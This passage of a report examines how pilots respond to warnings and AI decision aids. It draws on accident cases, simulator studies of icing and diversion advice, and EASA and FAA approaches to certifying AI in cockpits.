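Pilots who expect false alarms can disregard a correct warning, as a crash in Indonesia shows. On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight was heading towards Mount Salak in cloud. Its terrain warning sounded 38 seconds before impact, but the captain assumed the terrain database was at fault and switched the warnings off. The aircraft hit the mountain, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found in simulations that it could probably have avoided the mountain if the crew had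 started to climb within 24 seconds of the first warning.

Databases contain errors, so the captain's explanation was possible. But the crew could not see the ground, and climbing had very little downside, so they could have climbed first and checked the database afterwards. Their case is easier to judge than Überlingen because no other authority was telling them to do the opposite.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped at the wrong time

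The crew of Air France flight 447 received a correct stall warning that behaved like a faulty one. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, which the software treated as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The aircraft was falling so steeply that the measured airspeed dropped below this limit, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose, the angle became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose could silence it. A pilot going by the sound alone could have concluded that lowering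 the nose was causing the problem.

It isn't certain that this pilot did. The crew never discussed the pattern, and the pattern can't explain why they didn't respond to the first 54 seconds of warning. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, suggested several other reasons in its 2012 report. The pilots had little experience of stall warnings at high altitude. Brief warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have seemed false. The crew may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of flying too fast, which calls for the opposite response.

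The stall warning was false for the 737 MAX crews but true for this crew. Both had unreliable airspeed displays, so a rule to always believe the warning, or to always doubt it when the speeds disagree, would have been wrong in one of the cases. A useful system would have explained why the sound had stopped, because silence could mean either that the plane was no longer stalled or that the stall warning was unavailable.

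### TransAsia 235: the right message and the wrong engine

Pilots can also act against a correct indication without deciding that it is wrong. On 4 February 2015, a TransAsia Airways ATR 72 was climbing from Taipei when a faulty electrical connection caused the right propeller to turn its blades edge-on to the air, so it stopped producing thrust. The cockpit display correctly showed a failure of engine 2, the right engine. Seconds later, the captain said he would pull back the power on engine 1, which was still working.

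The other pilot asked the captain to wait and cross-check. But the crew reduced power on the healthy left engine and then shut it down. With neither engine producing thrust, the aircraft lost speed, stalled and crashed into a river. The captain realised only moments before impact that he had pulled back the wrong lever. Forty-three of the 58 people on board died.

Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found that the crew had not completed the procedure for identifying the failed engine before acting. The captain had also struggled with engine failures after take-off during training. Nothing suggests that he distrusted the display. He seems to have misjudged which engine had failed, or reached for the wrong lever, and stress then made the mistake harder to notice.

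Software might have helped this crew by comparing the lever the pilot was moving with the engine that had failed and warning of the mismatch. That comparison needs only two pieces of data and no AI, but the warning would have to be very reliable, because a false one during a real engine failure could make a crew hesitate over the correct lever. Fewer false alarms or a more accurate diagnosis would not have helped. The display already showed that engine 2 had failed, so an adviser that repeated this would have added little.

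Early in the take-off run, the crew had disregarded another correct indication. They noticed that the system for handling engine failures had not armed, but they continued. Again, they had no settled rule to follow, as the airline had no clear written policy telling ATR 72-600 crews to stop in that case.

### Which lessons apply to AI advice

The problem of rare events applies to any AI system that monitors a flight and issues alerts unprompted. If serious fuel leaks occur on 1 in 100,000 flights, and a system detects 99% of them but raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 normal flights, only about 1% of its leak alerts will be true. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Air Transat crew's suspicion of the computer was not absurd. Waiting for a second sign, such as the strange oil readings, would make the alert more believable, but more fuel would be lost in the meantime.

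The rarity of emergencies matters much less for advice that a pilot requests than for a warning, because a crew that asks where to divert already knows that something is wrong. Whether the crew should trust the recommendation depends mainly on how often the system recommends well in that kind of emergency. A few poor airport rankings on ordinary flights could still lead pilots to dismiss a good one after a failure.

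The Air France accident shows why crews need to know the reason when software changes its advice. If an airport disappears from the top of a list, for example, the crew must be able to tell whether its weather has worsened or the system has lost the weather report.

The rule adopted after Überlingen, that pilots must obey a resolution advisory, would be much harder to apply to diversion advice. A resolution advisory addresses one danger with a handful of possible instructions, using data that TCAS measures itself, and pilots train for it. Diversion advice weighs many criteria, some of which depend on judgement, and crews may know things that the software does not, such as a passenger's worsening condition or damage that no sensor can detect. Crews also usually have minutes to question the advice. Requiring them to follow it would remove the protection of leaving the decision to them.

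If an AI adviser recommends one airport and a dispatcher or controller suggests another, the crew has no rule for choosing between them. The Tupolev's pilots faced a similar conflict, though with less time. Airlines could settle part of the question beforehand without making the advice binding, for example by specifying which source has the most recent runway and weather data.

Compliance is also harder to interpret for diversion advice than for TCAS advisories, where researchers can treat nearly every unjustified failure to comply as an error. If crews reject 45% of an adviser's airport recommendations, that may reflect distrust or good judgement, depending on how many of the recommendations were poor. Researchers therefore need to measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately.

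## How the presentation of advice changes pilots' decisions

Software that finds a runway is wet can simply report that, mark the airport as doubtful or recommend a different one. To learn how much this choice affects pilots' decisions, researchers have to keep the underlying information the same and change only how it is presented. Few have done so with professional pilots. The recent trials at Telluride, in the Learjet and at DLR compared flying with and without an assistant, or compared two assistants that differed in many ways.

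### Showing the problem or the action

Advice can appear on a status display, which shows what is wrong, or a command display, which shows what to do. In-flight icing is a good test of the two displays because wing and tailplane stalls caused by ice need nearly opposite responses, and confusing them makes the stall worse. If an iced wing stalls, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If an iced tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot generally has to pull back and raise the flaps.

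Pilots often have little information with which to check a system's advice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit, so they would have trouble checking a software report of ice there.

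Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two types of icing display in a moving simulator. Of 27 commercial pilots, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that showed how to respond, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The displays were correct 70% of the time.

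Both displays helped when they were right and made pilots do worse than the group without a display when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates for the two displays combined:

| Information about the ice | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls in 100 approaches, while inaccurate information caused about 59. The stall rates therefore imply a minimum accuracy for the aid to be worth having:

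accuracy needed = (89 − 30) ÷ (89 − 18) = 83%

If the 70% accuracy applied to these approaches, pilots with an aid would have stalled on about 39% of them, more than pilots without one. The 83% is only a rough guide, even for icing. The 89% is almost exactly eight-ninths, so it may come from a small number of approaches. But the calculation shows why an aid that is usually right can still do harm. Developers could repeat it for any kind of advice after measuring the three rates.

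Inaccurate information did the most harm on the command display and in kinds of icing unfamiliar to the pilot. This is probably because a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should, whereas a pilot given a command can skip that step. In unfamiliar icing, the pilot has less knowledge to check either display against.

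Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to commands in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, thought a command could be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. A TCAS resolution advisory fits that description, since the crew has seconds to respond and the software measures the danger directly, but diversion advice usually doesn't. A recommendation to land at a particular airport works much like a command, while a table that marks problems at each airport is closer to a status display.

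Either kind of display also has to attract the attention of a pilot who is already reading several others. The icing researchers tested vibrations against the skin with 24 pilots, to signal when ice had started to form, where it was and how severe it had become. They considered this promising because it leaves the eyes and ears free.

### Showing how sure the system is

Software could help pilots tell right advice from wrong by showing how confident it is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with an icing aid based on a neural network. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment.

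McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls, were better at judging the aid's accuracy, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This last effect may be the most useful, because a pilot who knows that the aid is unsure has a reason to treat the first action as provisional and watch what the aircraft does next.

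The confidence display has also had a fairer test under time pressure than most features. It helped pilots who had to read it while flying an approach in an aircraft that could stall. Reading it probably took little effort, because they could take it in at a glance.

The display helps only if the confidence is accurate. Of all the advice given with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. This is hard to achieve when real conditions differ from the developers' data. Bragg and colleagues trained a network to estimate the severity of icing from flight data, and in simulation its estimates were almost always within 1% on a scale from a clean aircraft to a standard iced one. Much of that accuracy came from a precise model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in a real aircraft. In flight tests, turbulence seemed to distort the measurements the method relied on.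 If a network's confidence were based on simulation, it might therefore stay high in turbulence, when the estimates were worst.

Pilots may also need help combining probabilities. If each of five legs of a route has an independent 10% chance of severe weather, the chance of meeting it on at least one leg is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which few people would guess. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, university students doing a simplified task used combined estimates like this one, but trained pilots with familiar weather displays might ignore an unfamiliar number.

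### Thirty-two pilots and three diversions

The most direct comparison of ways to present diversion advice is *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), by Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues. They recruited 32 airline pilots, 30 of them first officers, and assigned eight to each of four versions of a tablet application. Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each.

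- **No AI:** the pilot could open the plain table once something had gone wrong.
- **Recommendations:** the software sorted the airports by its own score, recommended up to three and marked problems in yellow or red. This version also opened only after the problem had occurred.
- **Continuous hints:** the software marked possible problems throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. When the pilot entered the type of emergency, it adjusted the marks.
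- **Both:** the pilot had hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

Each pilot sat alone in an A320 simulator and thought aloud while dealing with three situations, in the same order for every pilot. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, and the software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers had designed this as good advice, to build some trust in the software, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose that airport.

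In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. The software recommended Casablanca, which the researchers expected pilots to resist. Four pilots who had helped with the design said they would stay within Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal. They included seven of the eight without AI, so the advice can't explain the choice. The result also shows the risk of designing software around what a few pilots say they would do.

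The third situation tested overreliance. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed the destination airport, Hamburg. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which looked good in the table. But Hanover was filling up because every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and the software had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the software ignored anything missing from the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

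| Hamburg closure, pilots out of eight | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Düsseldorf, Cologne or Frankfurt | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

### How much the Hanover result shows

Pilots who received recommendations were six times as likely to make the mistake as pilots without AI, but the 95% interval (0.92 to 39) is consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. The ratio was 4 for hints alone (0.56 to 28) and 3 for hints and recommendations together (0.39 to 23).

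Zhang and colleagues report a statistically significant result for recommendations (p = 0.02), but they used a one-sided test, which counts only chance differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.04. They also tested three versions against the same eight pilots, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons would put even 0.02 just outside the normal threshold for significance.

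The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is weaker still. Six pilots made the mistake with recommendations alone, and three made it with both. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 30% of experiments. The figure is about 60% for the gap between six and four. Continuous hints may well reduce overreliance, but this study is too small to show it.

The bottom row of the table further complicates the result, because two of the seven pilots without AI who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, and they never discussed the traffic. That leaves five pilots without AI against two with recommendations as evidence that recommendations stop pilots thinking about something the software has left out, and chance could easily produce that difference. Seven pilots chose Berlin without AI and none did with recommendations, a difference that chance would produce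 in only about 1 of 700 experiments. This comparison was picked out after the results were known, so it deserves some caution. Still, the software clearly seems to have changed where pilots went, though it is less certain that it changed what they thought about.

The information pilots could get from their company also limits what the study can show. Pilots who asked what their company preferred heard that it would accept Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. This applied to all four groups, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them. But a pilot with recommendations could hear Hanover from both the software and the company, and reasonably suppose that somebody at the company had checked for space. Some of the trust classified as overreliance on software may have been trust in the airline.

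The software also used no machine learning. The researchers set the weights in its scoring formula by hand, so the results apply to ranked lists in general but provide little evidence about how pilots would react to a learned model whose errors are less predictable. However, either kind of software can mistakenly leave out a factor, and a formula with many criteria is nearly as opaque to pilots as a neural network.

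Finally, the pilots decided alone, and the scenario ended when they named an airport. A second pilot might have mentioned the traffic, although crews did no better than individuals in the earlier experiment on automation bias. A controller would probably have told a real crew that Hanover was filling up. The mistake would then have used up time and fuel and left the crew with fewer airports within reach.

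### Why a red mark mattered when the pilot disagreed with it

Half the pilots with continuous hints chose Hanover, although their software never recommended it. One cause was that the AI versions marked the braking conditions at Berlin and some other airports in red. The runways there were slightly wet, and the table described braking as "medium to good". Pilots without AI saw the same words in plain type, and either dismissed them in a short comment or didn't mention them. Many pilots with AI found the red hard to ignore, even while saying that the braking was fine. One explained that red always looked bad to her intuitively, so she had considered Hanover.

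Airline pilots spend years in cockpits where red is reserved for warnings that need an immediate response. A pilot who decides that a particular red mark is wrong may still associate the color with urgency. Berlin and Hanover also both looked acceptable, so a slight impression that something was wrong with Berlin could have been enough to make a pilot choose Hanover.

The mark could also affect which airports pilots examined at all. Some scanned the table for airports without coloured marks and concentrated on those. They didn't look closely enough at the airports they had ruled out to see when a problem was trivial. Hanover's real problem was its traffic, but the software had no data on that and the table had no column for it, so Hanover appeared to have no problem.

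The version with recommendations had the same marks, so researchers can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the ranking. To do so, they would need to test a version that recommended airports without colouring the table. Designers could fix the marks without waiting for that test. They could reserve red for values outside the aircraft's limits and show the effect of a wet runway in the stop margin, where a pilot can see whether it matters. Neither change would add to the pilot's work.

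### What the advice did to decision times

Zhang and colleagues measured how long pilots took to name an airport after opening the application or switching it to emergency mode. The table shows the main differences between group averages.

| Situation | Comparison | Time saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations against no AI | 85 seconds | −4 to 174 |
| Engine failure | Hints against no AI | 99 seconds | 10 to 188 |
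| Engine failure | Both against no AI | 119 seconds | 30 to 208 |
| Heart attack | Both against recommendations alone | 82 seconds | −6 to 170 |
| Hamburg closure | All four versions | No significant difference | |

After the engine failure, all three AI versions seemed to save a minute or two. After the heart attack, pilots without AI were about as fast as those with only recommendations or only hints, because most checked only the nearest suitable airport. After the Hamburg closure, pilots took their time regardless of what was on their screens, because the situation was not urgent.

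Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with hints, and if anything were slightly slower in the two more urgent situations. They were unprepared for the recommendation and first had to check it, which used up much of the time it saved. Pilots given both hints and recommendations had often already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. This plausibly explains the 82-second gain, but the confidence interval includes zero. The researchers accepted a 10% risk of a chance result for this comparison instead of the usual 5%.

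The faster decision also saved little time compared with the choice of airport. Flying to Casablanca instead of Faro saved the passenger about ten minutes, seven times as much.

The measured times did not include the time pilots spent with the hints before anything went wrong. In the simulator, pilots had the hints for a couple of minutes before the problem, and they knew one was coming. In real flying, they would have the hints for hours at a time, on hundreds of flights where nothing happened. They might stop looking at the hints, as they do with nuisance alerts, and the advantage would disappear.

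Preparation also helped less when something interrupted it or when pilots had prepared for a different kind of landing. After the engine failure near Geneva, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine. The aircraft had moved by then, so they had to assess the airports again. Many real emergencies begin with a similar interruption. The crew of Qantas flight 32 worked through failure messages for so long that a plan made before the engine burst would have needed a thorough review. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had prepared for a quick landing nearby, but they needed an airport that suited the passengers and the company.

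### Explanations that pilots have time to read

Designers often try to prevent overreliance by adding an explanation of how the software reached its advice. In the research that Zhang and colleagues review, explanations often made people, even experts, trust wrong advice more, though one experiment found that explanations can reduce overreliance under certain conditions. Most of these studies used simple tasks and participants without professional training.

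Pilots may not read an explanation during an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed professional pilots two click-through prototypes for a diversion after a heart attack. One marked possible problems and offered more detail when the pilot selected a mark. The other ranked the airports. The pilots seemed to prefer the marks. They were unwilling to spend time in an emergency working out how far to trust the software, and wanted a guarantee beforehand that it was trustworthy.

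No developer can guarantee that every recommendation will be right, so this creates a conflict. The icing experiment suggests a partial solution, because the instructors did adjust their trust during an approach when they only had to read a changing confidence level. Storath and colleagues collected opinions about prototypes and didn't test pilots under time pressure, so pilots might do more in practice than they say they would. But reading a paragraph of reasoning is still much more demanding than reading one indicator.

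In the 2024 experiment, only three pilots asked why the software had recommended an airport, while 17 asked what its figures included. They wanted to know whether the flight time covered the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stop margin allowed for the failure. These questions have fixed answers, so designers can put the answers in the column headings and instructors can teach them in advance. Pilots then need almost no time to interpret the figures in an emergency. A pilot who doesn't know the answers loses time asking, or guesses and may land with less fuel than expected.

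The pilots had to ask because the application didn't make the answers clear. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether supplying the answers would improve decisions. The application used red and yellow marks to explain its recommendations, but at Berlin those marks misled people.

### Changing the criteria and negotiating

Pilots who disagree with a recommendation can do more than accept or reject it if the software lets them change its criteria. In the 2024 experiment, they could edit limits such as the minimum fuel on arrival and see the ranking change. Five pilots said they valued this. Several used it when the airport they wanted was missing from the recommendations. They relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant until the software recommended that airport, then took the result as confirmation of their choice.

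If a pilot adjusts the software until it recommends the airport he already prefers, the recommendation is little evidence that he has chosen well. Trying to get that recommendation can still be useful when it fails. One pilot reconsidered his preferred airport after no change he was willing to make led the software to recommend it. Software could make such attempts more informative by showing which criteria the pilot had relaxed and what each change sacrificed, such as 300 metres of stop margin.

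Editing takes time and attention, because the pilot has to decide what to change on the tablet and then read the new list. The researchers didn't time editing separately or compare versions with and without it, so how much of either it would take in an urgent situation is unknown. Computing should add little delay, since NASA's landing planner could update its ranking within seconds.

Some designers want advice to work as a negotiation, in which the pilot states a goal and the software offers options. Jay Shively and colleagues at NASA proposed three requirements for this: the pilot directs the software, can see the reasons for its options, and can pass information back to it. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes a mock-up that builds on these requirements, made in a European project called HAIKU. The mock-up helps a crew choose a new route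 or airport when the weather deteriorates. The pilot ranks passenger comfort, the airline's profit and a low mental workload for the crew, but can't trade away safety for any of them.

Six airline pilots tried three types of assistance on a flight from Marseille to Munich:

| Type of assistance | What the pilot received |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Three routes that put the pilot's main goal first |
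| Cooperative | One route for minor threats, three for others |
| Collaborative | Two routes, each a different compromise between the goals |

The pilots rated decision support the most useful and cooperative assistance the least useful, though all three scored above 5 out of 10. They decided quickly when they had only one route. Hentati and colleagues thought some may have accepted it because it was the only one offered, even though they didn't consider it the best. With two or three routes, pilots took longer and compared them more carefully.

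This fits what happened to the airline pilots who received a single poor route around the Texas storms. But six pilots talking through a mock-up can show only a tendency, and the researchers report no decision times and didn't put the pilots under emergency time pressure. The six pilots also had trouble understanding the workload goal. A crew that doesn't know what a setting means can't use it to negotiate, and has little time to learn during an emergency. In an urgent diversion, pilots may be better off with a few options and no goals to set, since landing safely and soon already outweighs comfort and profit.

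### Holding the advice back until the pilot has decided

If seeing a suggestion makes pilots start from the software's answer, the software could hide it until they have their own. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced overreliance, although people disliked it. Several pilots in their study also suggested it. One captain compared it with good practice between two pilots. He withholds his preference until the first officer has spoken, because if he names an airport first, the first officer tends to agree and the crew loses its second opinion.

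In the 2024 experiment, three of the eight pilots given recommendations set them aside and worked out their own options for Hamburg. Two of those three thought of the traffic at Hanover, and none of the other five did. The experiment didn't test delayed advice, though, and because these three chose to work that way, they may have been more careful to begin with.

The drawback of delaying the recommendation is that the pilot does the first part of the work without it. The decision times give a rough idea of how much time this might add. With the heart attack, pilots without AI were about as fast as those with recommendations, so a delay might have added almost no time. After the engine failure, pilots without AI took about 85 seconds longer. In the hardest weather cases that NASA tested, crews with a simple list sometimes needed more than 20 minutes, and making them finish before they saw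 any advice would defeat the purpose of the advice. A time limit would help, as would a button that reveals the advice at once, though a stressed pilot might press it every time.

Software could also hide its ranking and show a warning only when the pilot's choice has a definite problem, such as a closed runway or a crosswind beyond the aircraft's limit. The pilot would have nothing extra to read when the choice was sound. Pilots would have to know exactly which problems the software checked for, because they could easily take the absence of a warning as approval. At Hanover, it would have shown no warning because it had no data on the traffic.

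## Certification, responsibility and flying with fewer pilots

Pilots can allow for a gap like the missing traffic data at Hanover only if they know about it. Regulators therefore want the developer of an advisory system to state its purpose and limits, and then show that it works within those limits, before crews may rely on it. Most of the detailed requirements for AI are still proposals.

### How much authority the crew keeps

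The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI systems by how much authority the user keeps. Its 2024 concept paper sets out six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Sorting incoming information |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check every decision | Full | Setting up the aircraft for a landing the pilot has chosen |
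| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person steps in after an alert | Limited | One of a fleet of drones under a single operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | A flight that nobody oversees |

An assistant that ranks airports and leaves the rest to the crew would be Level 1B. If it could also set up the approach on request, it would be Level 2A for the whole flight, because a system takes the level of its most capable function. Developers who are unsure should assume the higher level.

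The 2024 scheme in EASA's AI guidance applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. It would not have assigned a level to the airport list that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the list's weights were set by hand. Yet the list seems to have changed where pilots went, and a hand-written ranking can mislead a crew in the same way as a learned one.

A system's level of authority is separate from the harm its failure could do. Aviation engineers give software an assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. EASA will at first limit models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models trained on unlabelled data to level D. Developers can't avoid these limits by adding a backup and claiming a lower level for the model.

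The assurance level for an AI adviser depends largely on what the developer assumes about the crew, because wrong advice is a serious hazard if pilots act on it but only a minor nuisance if they always catch it. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to the 737 MAX's stabilizer shows how much such an assumption can matter. A developer would need to measure how often crews accept the adviser's wrong advice before claiming that the consequences are minor.

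### The evidence a developer would need

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask anyone proposing an AI system. The questions cover which decisions the system may influence, what it should not be used for, and whether its tests included abnormal and extreme conditions. They also cover how the developer chose the data and how the operator will notice if performance worsens in service.

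The most important question in an emergency is whether pilots can realistically perform the role assigned to them. If a developer relies on the pilot to verify each recommendation, a crew with an engine fire may not have time to recheck the weather, runway and fuel figures for a suggested airport. EASA acknowledges that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

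EASA also wants explanations to suit the user and arrive at a useful time. An engineer investigating a bad recommendation may need to trace it through the model, while a pilot may only need to see that the weather report is two hours old. A developer could provide one kind of explanation well and the other badly.

### What is binding and what is proposed

EASA's AI guidance is not yet binding. The agency describes the objectives in its 2024 concept paper as a first usable set rather than definitive guidance, but it can refer to them when certifying a particular product. A developer who applied for approval today might still have to meet some of them.

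The formal rules began with NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but it closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

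EASA's first proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. A second will apply those standards to individual parts of aviation. The work affects EASA's rules for aircrew, among others. Those rules matter for software that advises pilots, because it may be safe only with crews who have practised rejecting its advice.

EASA also released a new version of its concept paper for comment in June 2026, which covers more AI techniques and explores Level 3, including flights on which the user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The 2024 paper left language models for later, and the agency still listed them among emerging technologies for its September conference.

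At that conference, a cockpit tool called FOR-DEC AI was one of 10 finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries in a competition. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says it helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, makes its reasoning traceable and leaves the decision to the pilot. Attendees voted for the winners, so a medal would show that people in the industry found the idea promising, not that the tool met any certification standard.

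The first approvals may come for narrower tasks. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* lists alerts that a landing aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic. Developers can check the output of both against measurable facts, whereas choosing a good diversion airport is partly a matter of judgement.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low, and distinguishes AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. The roadmap creates no new legal duties. Existing rules, such as the one on cockpit alerts, remain binding whether or not the equipment contains AI. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes the FAA as supportive of AI, but an applicant still has to show that a particular product is safe.

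### Why a model that changes its answer is hard to certify

Regulators accept that a recognised development process adequately removes errors from conventional software, and they don't usually assign the software a failure rate. Engineers write down what the program must do, build it to those requirements and test it against them. With a language model, nobody can inspect the line of code that opens the cowl flap during an engine fire, because no such line exists.

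EASA's substitute, called learning assurance, shifts much of the evidence to the data, the training and the model's performance on cases not used in training. The developer must define the conditions in which the model will work and show that the data represent them. This is difficult for emergencies, which are rare and varied. For example, DLR trained its airport-choice models on scenarios in which the aircraft was fully working, so those data could not support using the models after a rudder jam.

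A model with the run-to-run inconsistency seen in AeroCopilotBench may also pass a test by luck. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers, and a developer puts 500 emergencies to it once each:

chance of a perfect score = 0.999^500 ≈ 61%

The model would probably pass, but the regulator would learn little about whether its error rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. As with trial flights, the developer would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to show one below 1 in 1 million. A computer can produce that many answers, but somebody has to decide whether each one is safe.

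Developers can remove much of the variation in a language model's answers by freezing the model and having it always choose the most likely next word. Identical inputs would then normally produce identical answers, which would help instructors and accident investigators. But no two real emergencies produce identical inputs. A slightly different temperature reading or a differently worded question could still lead to a wrong answer, and the model would repeat the error every time those details recurred.

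Certification would be easier if the model only chose among approved checklists and conventional software displayed the steps. The developer would then have to test the model's choice from a limited set of checklists instead of every sentence it could write. EASA also expects that some models will estimate their own uncertainty and pass the estimates to a monitoring system, which could withhold advice the model was unsure of if those estimates were accurate.

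### A tablet is easier to approve than a cockpit display

An adviser built into the aircraft's displays must be certified as part of the aircraft, but a tablet application generally does not need to be. European and US regulators let airlines use applications on electronic flight bags if a failure or misuse would have at most a minor effect on safety. The airline evaluates the application, trains its crews and obtains its regulator's authorisation. The tablet's bracket, its power supply and any connection to the aircraft's systems still need technical approval.

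This makes a tablet attractive to developers, who can update an application far more easily than a certified display. It also lets researchers show crews prototypes such as Hawkeye sooner. The separation protects the aircraft too, because a tablet that only receives data can't move a control surface or silence an alert.

But the separation doesn't protect the crew from bad advice. An application that recommended the long runway at Colorado Springs in NASA's experiment could have caused a crash without interfering with the aircraft's systems. The mistake would have a minor effect only if crews caught it, so the lighter approval route, like a low assurance level, assumes that they will.

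Regulators could reasonably hold different functions of the same application to different standards. A pilot can check a displayed weather report against its source but has no similar way to check a neural network's ranking during a complex failure, so the ranking should require stronger evidence even if both appear on the same tablet.

### Who is responsible when the captain follows or rejects advice

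US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. A captain may therefore reject an airport that the software recommends, and remains in command when following its advice.

EASA similarly considers accountability unchanged for AI at Levels 1 and 2, where a person oversees the system. Level 3 would need separate consideration because the system has the authority to decide.

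After an accident, a court could hold several parties liable, even though the captain has command responsibility. The manufacturer may have supplied a defective model, or the airline may have failed to update its airport data or train its pilots. Investigators would also need to know what the crew saw, so the system would have to record the model's version, its inputs and the advice on the screen. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether the captain had rejected good advice or the system had shown different advice.

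The record of the system's recommendations could also put pressure on pilots. If a captain rejects a recommendation and the landing goes badly, the captain will have to justify that decision to the airline. A captain who follows bad advice can at least say that the approved system recommended it. If pilots expect a bad outcome to damage their careers more when they rejected the advice than when they followed it, they have a reason to follow advice they doubt.

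Airlines could reduce this pressure by judging the decision on what the crew knew at the time and by not treating rejecting the system's advice as misconduct in itself. The experiment by Mosier and colleagues suggests that reminding captains that they are responsible would probably do little.

### The case for fewer pilots and the case against

AI decision support might let airlines fly with fewer pilots if it took over enough of the second pilot's work. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone in cruise while the other rested. Some long flights that now carry three or four pilots could then carry two. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip.

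Supporters of flying with fewer pilots point to human error and a shortage of pilots. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) reports Boeing's estimate that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over two decades. It also quotes Matthew George, head of the start-up Merlin Labs, who says human error still causes 80% of accidents. Merlin has flown a Cessna Caravan on hundreds of test flights with a system that understands spoken instructions from a mock controller, answers by radio and flies the aircraft. On the flight CNN joined, the test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to a new course.

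Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN that newer systems can handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation and could improve safety, but that the technology needs much more work before people can trust it. George also says that pilotless passenger flights are far away and that Merlin wants to put AI alongside human pilots.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with over 79,000 members in the US and Canada, opposes replacing any pilots. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that two well-trained and rested pilots will always be an airliner's most important safety feature. The union has an interest in protecting jobs and Merlin has an interest in selling automation, so neither statement can replace a comparison of the risks.

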